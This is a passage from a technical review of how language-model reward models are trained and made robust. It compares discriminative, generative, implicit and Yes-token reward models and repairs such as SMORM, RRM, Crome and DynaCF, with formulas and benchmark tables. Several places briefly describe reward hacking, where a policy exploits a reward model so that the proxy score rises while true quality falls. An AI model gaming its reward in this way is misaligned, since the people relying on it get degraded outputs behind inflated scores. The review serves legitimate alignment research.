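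The linear head also gives reinforcement learning a graded score without needing a reference response or a vote. Its fixed scores rule out cyclic preferences and always yield a clear ranking.

Most of the repairs keep these advantages because they add computation only during training. The exception is the ensemble, an older repair that averages the scores of several reward models and so multiplies the compute needed for each score.

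### Protecting the language model's features

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* that training through a new linear head, whose weights start out random, distorts the features the language model learned in pretraining. With 8,000 training pairs, a model with frozen features scored 68.8% on HHH-Alignment, compared with 65.1% for an ordinary discriminative model. The two were level on MT-Bench, another out-of-distribution set of human preferences. More data removes the problem. With 400,000 pairs, the ordinary model scored 73.4% on HHH-Alignment and the model with frozen features scored 66.4%.

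Their remedy keeps the language model's original output layer, which predicts the next token, beside the reward head. Both use the same hidden representation, and training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\big[-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)\big] + \alpha\big[-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(y_c\mid x)\big)\big]$$

The first part is the Bradley-Terry loss. The second part rises when the model assigns the chosen response a low probability, so the network has to stay good at generating such responses while it learns to score them. By default, $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$. If "Dolphin and shark." has a log-probability of −9, the second bracket is 1.24 and adds only 0.012 to the loss. A longer response with a log-probability of −200 would add 0.2, which is comparable to the Bradley-Terry part.

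Yang and colleagues derive this kind of loss from a game in which an adversarial policy is optimized to exploit the reward model. Solving for the best adversary adds two terms to the loss, a DPO loss and a term that makes chosen responses more probable. They depart from the derivation by applying these terms to a separate output layer, so the derivation motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it works. In their experiments, the simpler term, which is the one in the formula, was the most reliable.

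Training started from a 2B Gemma model and used pairs from Unified-Feedback, which GRAM also used. With 400,000 pairs, the extra term raised in-distribution accuracy by only 1.1 points but raised HHH-Alignment accuracy by 6.4 points, to 79.8%. The benefit was larger with less data. In a version built on Mistral 7B, with 40,000 pairs and a linear reward head, the RewardBench score rose from 68.2% to 78.3%, and the score on the benchmark's reasoning section rose from 57.9% to 82.5%.

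Yang and colleagues also ran the text-generation loss on ordinary pretraining text instead of the chosen responses. With 400,000 pairs this worked about as well (79.2% on HHH-Alignment), which supports the idea that the extra term protects existing features. With 40,000 pairs it gave half the gain, so the model evidently also learns something from the chosen responses.

The remedy is partly generative, since the added term trains the network to write good responses. Generative verifiers were trained with a similar term, and GRAM has a separate training stage for this. The results therefore support the claim that a reward model does better when it keeps its language-modelling ability, but they count against the further claim that it must output its judgement as a token.

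The gains carried over to reinforcement learning with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization). With GPT-4o as the judge, a policy trained with the regularised 2B reward model beat one trained with the plain model on 68 of 100 prompts and lost on 27. Yang and colleagues also measured quality with a larger "gold" reward model that stands in for human raters. With the plain reward model, the gold score soon began to fall while the score the policy was maximising kept rising, whereas both scores rose with the regularised model.

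### Training on several attributes

A preference label gives a single verdict, but some datasets also rate each response on separate attributes. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, use such ratings to improve the ordinary score. (They are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who built the generative verifiers.) Their model, SMORM, has two linear heads on one network. One outputs the usual score, and the other predicts the attribute ratings. If $h$ is the hidden representation, $u$ and $W$ are the two heads and $a$ is the list of ratings, the loss is

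$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(u^{\top}(h_c-h_r)\big) + \lVert W^{\top}h-a\rVert^2$$

The two parts can use different responses. HelpSteer2 has human ratings of about 20,000 responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A network that represents only length can predict verbosity but not correctness, so the second part forces it to represent more than length. The first head can use this extra information but doesn't have to. After training, the first head can work alone, so scoring a response still takes one pass.

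The paper reports that SMORM, trained on 400,000 pairs, reaches accuracies of 76.0% in-distribution and 83.2% on HHH-Alignment, against 73.8% and 79.6% for the next best method. With 40,000 pairs, SMORM's HHH-Alignment score is lower than the one Yang and colleagues report for their own method. All the models in the table start from the same 2B Gemma model, and the hidden-state figures come from Yang and colleagues.

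| Training pairs | Reward model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Plain discriminative | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| | Hidden-state regularisation | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| | SMORM | 76.0 | 83.2 | 73.4 |
| 40,000 | Plain discriminative | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| | Hidden-state regularisation | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| | SMORM | 72.9 | 77.4 | 73.0 |

SMORM was also trained on the HelpSteer2 ratings, which the other models were not, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the new loss from that of the new labels. In a smaller experiment that used the same responses for both parts of the loss, SMORM raised a 3B model's RewardBench score from 52.9% to 56.4%. That experiment doesn't fully isolate the loss either, because the ratings contain more information than the preference labels.

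Zhang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, training both heads together gives more accurate scores than training either alone. The proof shows that the extra ratings reduce random error in the shared network, but it assumes that systematic error is already close to zero. A shortcut present throughout the training set is a systematic error, so the proof does not cover it.

They also tested a harder case in reinforcement learning, where the policy's prompts came from a different source than the reward model's training pairs. When SMORM's attribute head rated the answers, the policy trained with the plain reward model had improved only in complexity and verbosity, and had got worse in helpfulness, correctness and coherence. The policy trained with SMORM had improved on all five. This result is partly circular, because the attribute head shares a network with the reward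 that SMORM's policy was trained to maximise. In a more independent check on 500 prompts, GPT-4o preferred SMORM's policy to the one trained with hidden-state regularisation 69.5% of the time when the reward models were trained on 40,000 pairs, and 65.7% of the time when they were trained on 400,000.

The same paper calls hidden-state regularisation unstable. When the regularisation weight varied from 0.01 to 10, RewardBench accuracy ranged from about 45% to 65% and stayed below the plain model's. Yang and colleagues recommend a weight of 0.01 or less and found 0.1 too high, so most of the tested range is above what they would use.

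### Changing the pairs

Other repairs change the training data rather than the network. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) distinguishes methods that weaken the link between shortcuts and the reward from methods that strengthen the link between real quality and the reward. RRM belongs to the first group.

RRM adds training pairs whose labels depend on the prompt and where shortcuts don't help. For each prompt, it takes the two responses from each of two other randomly chosen prompts. These four responses and the prompt's own two form fifteen possible pairs, fourteen of them new. Eight of the new pairs contain one of the prompt's own responses and one from another prompt, and the prompt's own response is labeled the winner. The other six contain only responses from other prompts and are labeled ties. Under the ocean prompt, "Dolphin and shark."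 beats a long, nicely formatted answer about income tax, and the tax answer ties with a one-line recipe.

A model that only counts tokens now does badly, with an accuracy of about 53% over the nine pairs that have a winner. It still gets 80% of the original pairs right, but only about half of the eight new ones, because borrowed responses are as likely to be longer as shorter.

The repair raised the label-token model's RewardBench accuracy from 80.61% to 84.15%. Liu and colleagues also used the original and repaired reward models to train policies with DPO. On AlpacaEval-2, which measures how often a policy's answers beat those of a reference model, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 33.46% with the original to 52.49% with the repaired model. Zhang and colleagues object that the many extra pairs make training compute-intensive, and that nobody has shown that RRM prevents reward hacking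 in reinforcement learning itself.

The method can also leave a length bias in place. A model could give every off-topic response a score of 0 and every on-topic response a score of 10 plus a bonus for length. It would get all fourteen new pairs right and still prefer the longer of two on-topic responses. The RRM paper's proof that the augmented data remove the influence of shortcuts covers only features that act independently of the prompt. It doesn't cover this example, where length affects the score only when the response fits the prompt.

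*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, which adds training pairs that could close this gap. A language model first lists the attributes that make an answer to the prompt good, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites a response to make one of these attributes better or worse while changing as little else as possible. For example, it might change "Dolphin and shark." to "Dolphin and horse.", which is on topic and just as long, but wrong. Crome also matches pairs of responses with unrelated prompts and labels each pair a tie. For a Bradley-Terry model, a tie means a target probability of 0.5, so the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal.

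The paper reports gains of up to 5.4% in average accuracy on RewardBench and up to 13.2% on its safety section. But the criteria come from the language model that lists the attributes, so the repaired reward model partly inherits that model's standards for a good answer.

### Giving suspicious pairs less weight

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original pairs but gives some of them less weight. Before training, it uses simple rules to produce several versions of each chosen response that keep the meaning but change surface features, for instance by removing bold type or flattering phrases. During training, it measures how much the score margin changes when one of these versions replaces the original. A large change suggests that the reward model is relying on surface features.

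Let $m$ be the original margin and $m'_k$ the margin with the $k$-th of $K$ rewritten versions. The sensitivity of the pair is

$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lvert m-m'_k\rvert + \mu\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}[m'_k<0]$$

The first part is the average change in the margin. The second adds a penalty, set by $\mu$, for each version that makes the rejected response win. The pair's weight and its loss are then

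$$w = \max(w_{\min},\, 1-\gamma s), \qquad \mathcal{L} = -w\log\sigma(m)$$

with $\gamma = 1$ and $w_{\min} = 0.1$.

Suppose the chosen response to the ocean prompt is "Great question! Two ocean animals are **dolphins** and **sharks**." and scores 1.2, while the rejected response scores 0.4. The margin is 0.8 and the ordinary loss is 0.37. Without the bold type the chosen response scores 1.0, so the margin falls to 0.6, a change of 0.2. Without "Great question!" it scores 0.3, so the margin becomes −0.1, a change of 0.9, and the preference flips. The average change is 0.55, and one of the two versions caused a flip. With $\mu = 0.5$, a value picked for this example,

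$$s = 0.55 + 0.5\times 0.5 = 0.80, \qquad w = \max(0.1,\, 1-0.80) = 0.20$$

The pair's loss drops from 0.37 to 0.07, and its influence on the model's parameters shrinks by the same factor. If both changes had been 0.1 with no flip, the weight would have been 0.9.

The sensitivities have to be up to date. When Liu and colleagues computed them once, before training, a 4B model scored 66.4% on RM-Bench, below the plain Bradley-Terry model's 69.0%. Recomputing them throughout training gave 73.1%. Scoring the extra versions increased training compute by about 12%. Adding the rewritten responses as training pairs lowered the score slightly.

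RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can distinguish substance from style. In its hard section, the correct response is concise and the wrong one is detailed. DynaCF raised a 4B model's score on this section from 41.3% to 50.0% and an 8B model's from 49.8% to 54.4%. Guessing would score 50%, so the 4B model no longer favoured the wrong response, but it still couldn't identify the better one. The 8B model gained only 0.6 and 0.1 points on two broader benchmarks.

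### Shortcuts the designer didn't think of

One objection is that each repair removes only the shortcuts its designer thought of. This applies well to DynaCF, whose rules cover length, formatting, verbosity and tone, and only in the chosen response. The hard section of RM-Bench, meanwhile, mostly tests length and detail. The objection applies even more to ODIN, an older method that trains a separate head to absorb the effect of length. In Zhang and colleagues' out-of-distribution test, the gold score fell during PPO despite ODIN's correction for length.

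RRM is less exposed because it works against any feature unrelated to the prompt, even one that nobody has identified. It doesn't protect against shortcuts that depend on the prompt, such as flattery. Whether a response agrees with the user depends on the opinion stated in the prompt, so RRM would treat that agreement as a sign of quality.

Crome was designed with this objection in mind and names no shortcuts. The paper reports that it was more robust than the baselines on reWordBench, which checks whether a model's judgements stay the same when the text is changed without altering its meaning. This is the most direct test of untargeted shortcuts in these papers.

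Regularisation doesn't require a list of shortcuts either. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty called BSR, which discourages extreme scores by pushing the rewards in each training batch to sum to zero. The penalty doesn't refer to length, yet reinforcement learning with the resulting reward model cut the length of the policy's answers by 40% and raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 7%. Yang and colleagues and the SMORM paper also test on unfamiliar data, but their benchmarks differ from the training data in many ways at once, so we can't tell from a higher score which shortcut, if any, the model stopped using.

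### Repaired models and generative ones

None of the papers on hidden-state regularisation, SMORM and DynaCF trains a generative reward model on the same pairs as its repaired discriminative one. RRM compares a label-token model with a repaired label-token model. Yang and colleagues list GPT-4 as a judge on RewardBench, where their largest model scored 87.0% and the better of two GPT-4 versions scored 85.9%. But GPT-4 wasn't trained on their preference data.

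Three of the papers trained reward models on 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback and used two of the same tests, so their results can be compared indirectly. The table gives each model's gain, in points, over the plain discriminative model trained from the same starting model.

| Reward model | Starting model | HHH-Alignment | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state regularisation | Gemma 2B | +6.4 | +2.6 |
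| SMORM (with attribute ratings) | Gemma 2B | +9.8 | +4.6 |
| Plain label-token | LLaMA 3B | +1.1 | +6.0 |
| Plain label-token | LLaMA 8B | +4.3 | +5.9 |
| GRAM | LLaMA 3B | +5.8 | +10.8 |
| GRAM | LLaMA 8B | +9.4 | +11.0 |

On HHH-Alignment, both repairs improve the score more than switching to a plain label-token model does. On RewardBench they improve it less, and GRAM is well ahead. The starting models differ in size and family, so the table doesn't show which approach is better. It does show that the plain discriminative model is a weak baseline, and much of the evidence for generative training comes from comparisons with it.

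## The view that the read-out matters more than the loss

A third view is that differences between reward models come mostly from the read-out, the step that turns the network's output into a reward. On this view, the choice between the Bradley-Terry loss and the label-token loss matters little because the two are nearly the same function. Wang and colleagues worked out how close the two losses are. Razin and colleagues found that changing only the read-out, with the loss fixed, made the models generalise very differently.

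### The label-token loss as a Bradley-Terry loss

A language model computes a number called a logit for every token that could come next, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Suppose that A and B are the only possible tokens and that A is the correct label. If $z_A$ and $z_B$ are the two logits and $d = z_A - z_B$ is their difference, then

$$\pi(\mathrm{A}) = \frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A}+e^{z_B}} = \sigma(d), \qquad \pi(\mathrm{B}) = \sigma(-d)$$

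The plain label-token loss is therefore $-\log\sigma(d)$, which is the Bradley-Terry loss with $d$ in place of the score margin.

Label smoothing moves a small share $\epsilon$ of the target probability from the correct label to the wrong one, so the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-\epsilon)\log\sigma(d) - \epsilon\log\sigma(-d)$$

Since $\log\sigma(-d) = \log\sigma(d) - d$, this simplifies to

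$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(d) + \epsilon d$$

Wang and colleagues call this a regularised Bradley-Terry loss. A real language model has thousands of other tokens in its vocabulary, which add a term to the loss that grows with the probability the model assigns to them. This term is close to zero once the model has learned to answer only A or B.

On a pair that the model can fit, the plain loss keeps pushing $d$ upwards. With smoothing, the slope of the loss is $\sigma(d) - (1-\epsilon)$, which is zero when the model gives the correct label a probability of exactly $1-\epsilon$. The minimum is at

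$$d = \ln\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}$$

For $\epsilon = 0.1$, the value used in GRAM, that is $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. Beyond this point training pushes $d$ back down.

| Logit difference $d$ | Probability of the correct label | Plain loss | Loss with $\epsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.60 |

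This derivation does not require $d$ to come from tokens. A developer could add the same term to a discriminative model's loss, with the score margin as $d$, so smoothing is not an advantage specific to generative training.

The read-outs of the two models are also more alike than they look. A language model computes each logit by multiplying the hidden representation $h$ with a vector of weights for that token, so

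$$d = \langle U_A, h\rangle - \langle U_B, h\rangle = \langle U_A - U_B,\, h\rangle$$

This is a linear head with the weights $U_A - U_B$, which pretraining has already set.

### Separate scores and joint comparisons

Because a discriminative model scores the two responses separately, its rankings are always transitive, and swapping the responses only changes the sign of $d$.

A label-token model that reads both responses has neither property, because its $d$ is a function of the whole text, including the order of the responses. In the earlier ocean example, the model gave "Dolphin and shark." a probability of 0.69 when it came first and 0.57 when it came second. In logits, its lead over the longer answer was 0.80 in the first case and 0.28 in the second. The average, 0.54, reflects the content of the two answers, and position adds or subtracts 0.26. Averaging the probabilities over both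 orders, as GRAM does, makes the verdict independent of the order, but it does not rule out cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

Whether cycles matter depends on how the reward model is used. In reinforcement learning, GRAM compares every answer to a prompt with the same reference response, so each answer gets a single score and the ranking is transitive again. But the ranking can change with the reference, and the higher-scoring of two answers may still lose when the model compares them directly.

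To rank a list of responses, Wang and colleagues pick one at random as the reference and give it a score of 0.5. If they only need the best response, they can instead go through the list, comparing the current best with the next response and keeping the winner. With the cycle above, this search returns C if the responses come in the order A, B, C, and A if the order is B, C, A. A discriminative model would return the same response for both orders.

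### The earlier finding about implicit models

Implicit reward models can use the same Bradley-Terry loss as discriminative models, which lets researchers study the read-out separately from the loss. *Direct Preference Optimization* did not settle how well models trained with DPO generalise to unfamiliar data compared with models that learn from an explicit reward function, but its first results suggested that they could generalise about as well as policies trained with PPO.

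Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, tested the reward models themselves. They trained discriminative and implicit reward models from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B on three preference datasets: UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF (human-labelled conversations between people and Anthropic's Claude) and Chatbot Arena (human votes between two chat models). They tested each reward model on held-out pairs from the dataset it was trained on and on five other datasets.

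The discriminative and implicit models were about equally accurate in-distribution, with the discriminative model ahead in 52% of the experiments. Out-of-distribution, it was ahead in over 90%, and the implicit model's accuracy was 3 points lower on average and 7 points lower at worst. The implicit model could be less accurate out-of-distribution even when it was more accurate in-distribution. With Gemma 7B trained on HH-RLHF, the implicit model scored 75.3% in-distribution and 66.3% on the other datasets, while the discriminative model scored 71.7% and 68.3%.

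Lin and colleagues also changed the prompts and the responses separately. They changed the prompts by training models on summaries of Reddit posts and testing them on summaries of news articles. Then they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had a newer language model, Llama 3 8B, write the responses. The implicit models did worse under both changes.

The implicit model sometimes did better. When Gemma 2B was trained on Chatbot Arena, the implicit model was about 1 point better on two of the unfamiliar datasets, and it scored 60.1% on RewardBench against the discriminative model's 56.3%. The training settings also differed, because each kind of model used the settings that gave it the best in-distribution accuracy on UltraFeedback. The implicit models went through the data twice, and the discriminative models went through it once with a higher learning rate.

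The gap affected policies too. In one experiment, a policy based on Gemma 2B wrote eight responses to each prompt, a reward model picked the best and the worst, and the policy was trained on these pairs with DPO. After two rounds, the policy's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval had risen from 10.1% to 13.9% with the discriminative reward model and to 11.1% with the implicit one.

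### Judging an answer without being able to write it

One explanation for the gap is that an implicit model has a harder task. It can raise a response's reward only by making the response more probable, so it seems to have to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. If so, it should do worse than a discriminative model where writing a correct answer is much harder than checking one.

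Razin and colleagues prove that this reasoning is wrong. They multiply the reference model's probability of every correct answer by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. The implicit reward is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the new and old probabilities, so every correct answer scores exactly $\delta$ more than every incorrect one, and the new model ranks all such pairs perfectly. But its total probability of writing a correct answer is at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times the reference model's.

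If $\delta = \beta$, that factor is about 2.7. A model that previously found a correct answer once in a billion attempts would now find one at most about 2.7 times in a billion, and would still be useless for solving problems. The bound allows far more growth for larger margins and so is less informative there, but a ranking is correct whenever the margin is above zero.

The proof shows that such a model exists but not that training will find it, so the paper also reports an experiment. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a graph that visits every vertex exactly once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds one efficiently in every graph. Each prompt described a graph with ten vertices and at least one Hamiltonian cycle. The chosen response listed the vertices in an order that forms such a cycle, and the rejected response listed them in one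 that doesn't.

They trained both kinds of reward model on 1,000 such pairs, starting from Pythia-1B, a small open language model. On 200 new pairs, the discriminative model was right on 98.0% and the implicit model on 99.3%, a difference of two or three pairs. They then had the implicit model write one cycle for every graph in the training and test sets, and none of the cycles was correct.

A model can therefore learn to judge answers through the probabilities it assigns to them without learning to write them. As Razin and colleagues note, the difficulty of writing answers may still help explain why policies trained with DPO often do worse than policies trained with reinforcement learning, because a policy has to write.

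### How one training step changes other scores

Their own explanation starts from a single training step on a prompt $x$ with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$. They ask how this step changes the reward for some other response $y'$ to a prompt $x'$. To simplify the algebra, they assume that the hidden representations stay fixed and that training changes only the last layer, which is the linear head in a discriminative model and the matrix of token weights $U$ in an implicit model.

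For the discriminative model, the step adds a multiple of $h_{x,y_c} - h_{x,y_r}$ to the head. The reward for the other response changes by

$$\Delta r(x',y') = \eta\, g\, \big\langle h_{x',y'},\; h_{x,y_c} - h_{x,y_r} \big\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the probability the model currently gives to the wrong choice, so the step grows with the model's error. The inner product is positive when the representation of $y'$ is closer in direction to the chosen response's than to the rejected one's.

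The words of $y'$ affect this equation only through the representation of $y'$. Language models tend to give similar representations to texts with similar meanings. If training favours "Dolphin and shark.", the score of "A shark and a dolphin" should therefore rise too, and perhaps also the score of a French translation that shares hardly any tokens with the original.

An implicit model adds up log-probabilities token by token, so its equation compares every token of the new response with every token of the training responses. To a close approximation,

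$$\Delta r(x',y') = \eta\, g\, \beta^2 \Big( \sum_{k,l} \rho_{k,l}(y_c)\, \langle h'_k, h^{c}_l \rangle - \sum_{k,l} \rho_{k,l}(y_r)\, \langle h'_k, h^{r}_l \rangle \Big)$$

where $h'_k$ is the representation just before the $k$-th token of $y'$, and $h^c_l$ and $h^r_l$ are the representations just before the $l$-th token of the chosen and the rejected response. The inner products do the same work as before, but each now has a coefficient that depends on the tokens themselves. For a training response $v$ it is

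$$\rho_{k,l}(v) = \mathbb{1}[y'_k = v_l] - \pi(y'_k \mid x, v_{<l}) - \pi(v_l \mid x', y'_{<k}) + \big\langle \pi(\cdot \mid x', y'_{<k}),\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, v_{<l}) \big\rangle$$

The coefficient starts at 1 if the two tokens are the same and at 0 if they differ. The next two terms subtract the probability the model gives each token in the other's place. The last term adds the overlap between the model's two sets of next-token probabilities.

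Suppose the chosen response has "yes" where the new response has "certainly". In both places the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 and "certainly" 0.4, with the rest spread thinly over other tokens. The overlap is about $0.5^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.41$. If the new response had also used "yes", the coefficient would be $1 - 0.5 - 0.5 + 0.41 = 0.41$. With "certainly", it is $0 - 0.4 - 0.5 + 0.41 = -0.49$.

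The more similar the two contexts are, the more this part of the step lowers the reward for "certainly", although the two words mean the same thing here. The coefficient is most likely to be negative when either token would have fitted in the other's place, as with synonyms. The same effect in the second sum can raise the reward for a paraphrase of a rejected response. This happens because token probabilities must sum to one and therefore compete, whereas a linear head has no such competition.

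### Responses made of new tokens

Razin and colleagues turn this into a theorem for an extreme case. The theorem still assumes that representations are fixed, and adds that every training response is a single token. It also assumes that both kinds of model can rank the whole training set correctly and that the learning rate is small enough for gradient descent to converge. The test responses are also single tokens, none of which appears as a response in training.

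Both models then learn to rank the training pairs perfectly. On the test pairs, the implicit model's accuracy stays at exactly 50% throughout training. If the training responses are "yes" and "no", the loss changes only the weights for those two tokens. The weights for "certainly" and "never" don't change, so their rewards stay equal, and each tie counts as half a correct answer.

The discriminative model can do better. Its head gradually turns towards the direction of $u^*$, the shortest vector that separates the chosen from the rejected representation by at least 1 in every training pair. After enough training, the model correctly ranks every test pair that $u^*$ ranks correctly. The number of such pairs depends on the representations, so the theorem shows that the discriminative model can generalise but doesn't guarantee that it will.

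The theorem's assumptions are restrictive. In ordinary training the whole network changes, which can also change the probabilities of tokens that never appeared in the training responses. Real responses are long and reuse many of the same tokens. The theorem isolates one mechanism, and only experiments can show how much it matters in practice.

Razin and colleagues found a drastic effect in a small experiment in which they trained all the weights. They trained both kinds of reward model from four small language models on 80 prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, then tested them on 40 new prompts. Four hand-written chosen responses expressed agreement, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four rejected ones expressed disagreement, such as "My judgement: no". They also replaced the responses with paraphrases, such as "My response would be certainly" for agreement and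 "I lean toward nope" for disagreement.

The discriminative and implicit models were both perfectly accurate on the original wording, even with new prompts. On the paraphrases, the discriminative models were still perfect, but the implicit models were only about 2% accurate. That is far worse than guessing, so they had learned something that systematically favoured the wrong paraphrase.

The choice of wording may have made the result more extreme. Half of the original rejected responses begin with "My", as do both paraphrased chosen responses. An implicit model that had learned to make "My" less probable at the start of a response would penalise the responses it should prefer. This would still be an example of the problem, since the same wording did not mislead the discriminative models. But it means that the 2% is weak evidence of how often implicit models fail on ordinary paraphrases.

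### Rewording and changes of domain

The larger experiments use realistic data and six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. In the general-chat setting, Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback until the models ranked over 99% of those pairs correctly. They tested the effect of rewording by having GPT-4.1 paraphrase the responses in 200 held-out pairs or translate them into French or Spanish. They tested a change of domain on the maths and code pairs in RewardBench and on pairs from RewardMATH, a set of correct and incorrect maths solutions.

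The maths setting uses 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH for training. The RewardBench maths pairs count as the rewording test because they cover the same subject but come from another source. Chat and code count as new domains.

The table gives averages over the six models. The margin is the average absolute difference between the two rewards in a pair, divided by the standard deviation of the model's rewards to make margins comparable.

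| Training data | Test | Accuracy, discriminative | Accuracy, implicit | Margin, discriminative | Margin, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | In-distribution | 75.2% | 64.6% | 1.01 | 0.81 |
| | Rewording | 66.5% | 60.2% | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| | New domain | 62.1% | 72.0% | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| RewardMATH | In-distribution | 97.1% | 97.2% | 1.60 | 1.38 |
| | Rewording | 98.8% | 51.5% | 1.67 | 1.04 |
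| | New domain | 50.5% | 51.7% | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The implicit models do worse under rewording in both settings, as the theory predicts. On the English paraphrases, the discriminative model was more accurate in every comparison, across all six language models and three training runs. The paraphrases seem sound, since a manual check of 40 found only one that changed the meaning.

The theory could also explain the gap on ordinary held-out chat pairs. Those pairs cover the same kind of material as the training pairs but in different words, so they already resemble a rewording test. Lin and colleagues found almost no such gap, but they trained on far more data. A larger training set covers more ways of phrasing an answer, which might account for the difference, though neither paper tests this.

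The discriminative models have larger margins in every row. This is another point in favour of the linear head, because a policy trained with reinforcement learning learns little from rewards that hardly differ between responses.

The 98.8% in the maths setting needs some caution, because models this small can hardly check maths solutions so reliably after 1,000 examples. The correct and incorrect solutions may well differ in some simpler way, such as style, that is the same in both datasets. If so, the discriminative models recognised that feature in new wording and the implicit models didn't, but neither had learned to judge maths. Greater robustness to rewording would then help a shortcut carry over, as it would a good criterion.

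When the domain changes, the result reverses on some tests. After training on UltraFeedback, the implicit models led by 73.7% to 51.3% on RewardBench maths and by 83.0% to 75.4% on code, while the two kinds were level on RewardMATH. After training on RewardMATH, the implicit models led by 74.0% to 60.4% on code. Both kinds scored below 50% on the chat pairs, so their nearly equal averages in the last row of the table partly reflect a shared failure.

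Razin and colleagues leave explaining the implicit models' lead to future work, and the lead may not be stable. When Lin and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on UltraFeedback, the discriminative model scored 83.0% on RewardBench's reasoning section, which consists of maths and code, and the implicit model scored 71.7%. Razin and colleagues found the opposite with the same training source and similar test material. The two groups used different training sets and settings, so the implicit models' weakness under rewording is much better established than their strength in new domains.

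They also tested two other possible causes of the gap, using Llama 3.1 8B. First, an implicit reward depends on the network's representations in the middle of the response, which might be misleading before the sentence is complete. But a discriminative model whose head used the average representation over the whole response behaved like an ordinary discriminative model. Second, an implicit reward subtracts the log-probability under the reference model, but leaving that out made no important difference. The remaining candidate is the use of token probabilities as the reward.

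### Models that answer "Yes"

These results would be easy to misread as a defeat for generative reward models, since an implicit model is a language model that can write answers. Razin and colleagues therefore ran the same analysis on the yes-or-no kind of label-token model, which reads one response at a time and uses the probability of "Yes" as its reward. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\pi(\mathrm{Yes}\mid x,y_c) - \log\pi(\mathrm{No}\mid x,y_r)$$

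Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, this loss fixes the zero point of the scale, because it trains the model to give the chosen response a high reward and the rejected response a low one.

With fixed representations, their equation for a training step becomes simple if "Yes" and "No" share all the probability. Let $p_c$, $p_r$ and $p'$ be the probabilities of "Yes" for the chosen, the rejected and the new response, and let $h_c$, $h_r$ and $h'$ be the representations just before the verdict. Then, to a close approximation,

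$$\Delta r(x',y') = 2\eta\, p'(1-p')\big[(1-p_c)\langle h',h_c\rangle - p_r\langle h',h_r\rangle\big]$$

The reward rises if the new response's representation resembles the chosen response's, and falls if it resembles the rejected one's. The factors $1-p_c$ and $p_r$ measure how wrong the model is about each training response. As in the discriminative model, the response tokens matter only through the representations. The tokens that compete for probability here are "Yes" and "No", as the task requires.

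The experimental results are consistent with this view. In the agree-or-disagree test, the Yes-token models also handled the paraphrases perfectly. After training on UltraFeedback, they scored 71.4% in-distribution, 66.6% under rewording and 61.6% in new domains. These scores are close to those of the discriminative models, except in-distribution, where they are 3.8 points lower. After training on RewardMATH, the Yes-token models scored 97.9%, 91.8% and 56.3% on the same three tests. Their score under rewording was 7 points below that of the discriminative models but 40 points above that of the implicit ones.

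The main distinction in these experiments is therefore between models that compute the reward from a representation of the whole response and models that compute it from the probabilities of the response's own tokens, rather than between models that output a number and models that output a token. Results on implicit models should not count as evidence against label-token or critique-writing models. They also don't settle questions about classifiers that model the input text, because those train with a different loss.

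Discriminative and implicit models share a loss but differ by up to 47 points, while discriminative and Yes-token models have somewhat different losses but mostly differ by a few points. This supports the third view, but only for the choice between the standard losses. Other changes to the loss can still matter, since the text-generation term described in the previous section improved discriminative models considerably without changing how they output the reward.

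The results on Yes-token models give mixed support to the first view. If predicting a token were enough to make a reward model generalise better, these models should have beaten the discriminative ones in new domains. They did after training on RewardMATH, with higher accuracy on all five tests and an average lead of 5.8 points, but not after training on UltraFeedback. This makes it less likely that the verdict token alone produced GRAM's advantage on RewardBench. GRAM also reads both responses together, which none of the models in Razin and colleagues' experiments did.

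## What discriminative training memorises

Accuracy on test pairs measures how often a reward model is right, but not whether it learned a general criterion from its training pairs or memorised them. Verhoeven and colleagues distinguished the two in discriminative reward models and concluded that the models memorise the wrong pairs. They had no generative model for comparison, so their results are better evidence of what these models memorise than of why they memorise it.

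### Why memorising can help

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argues that learning from many kinds of data requires memorising, though memorising is usually considered a failure to learn. Such data contain a few common types of example and many rare ones. A dataset of bird photographs, for example, may have only one picture with a given combination of species, angle and background. If the other pictures give little information about its label, a learning algorithm can label it correctly only by memorising it. Doing so will probably also help the algorithm label later pictures of the same type.

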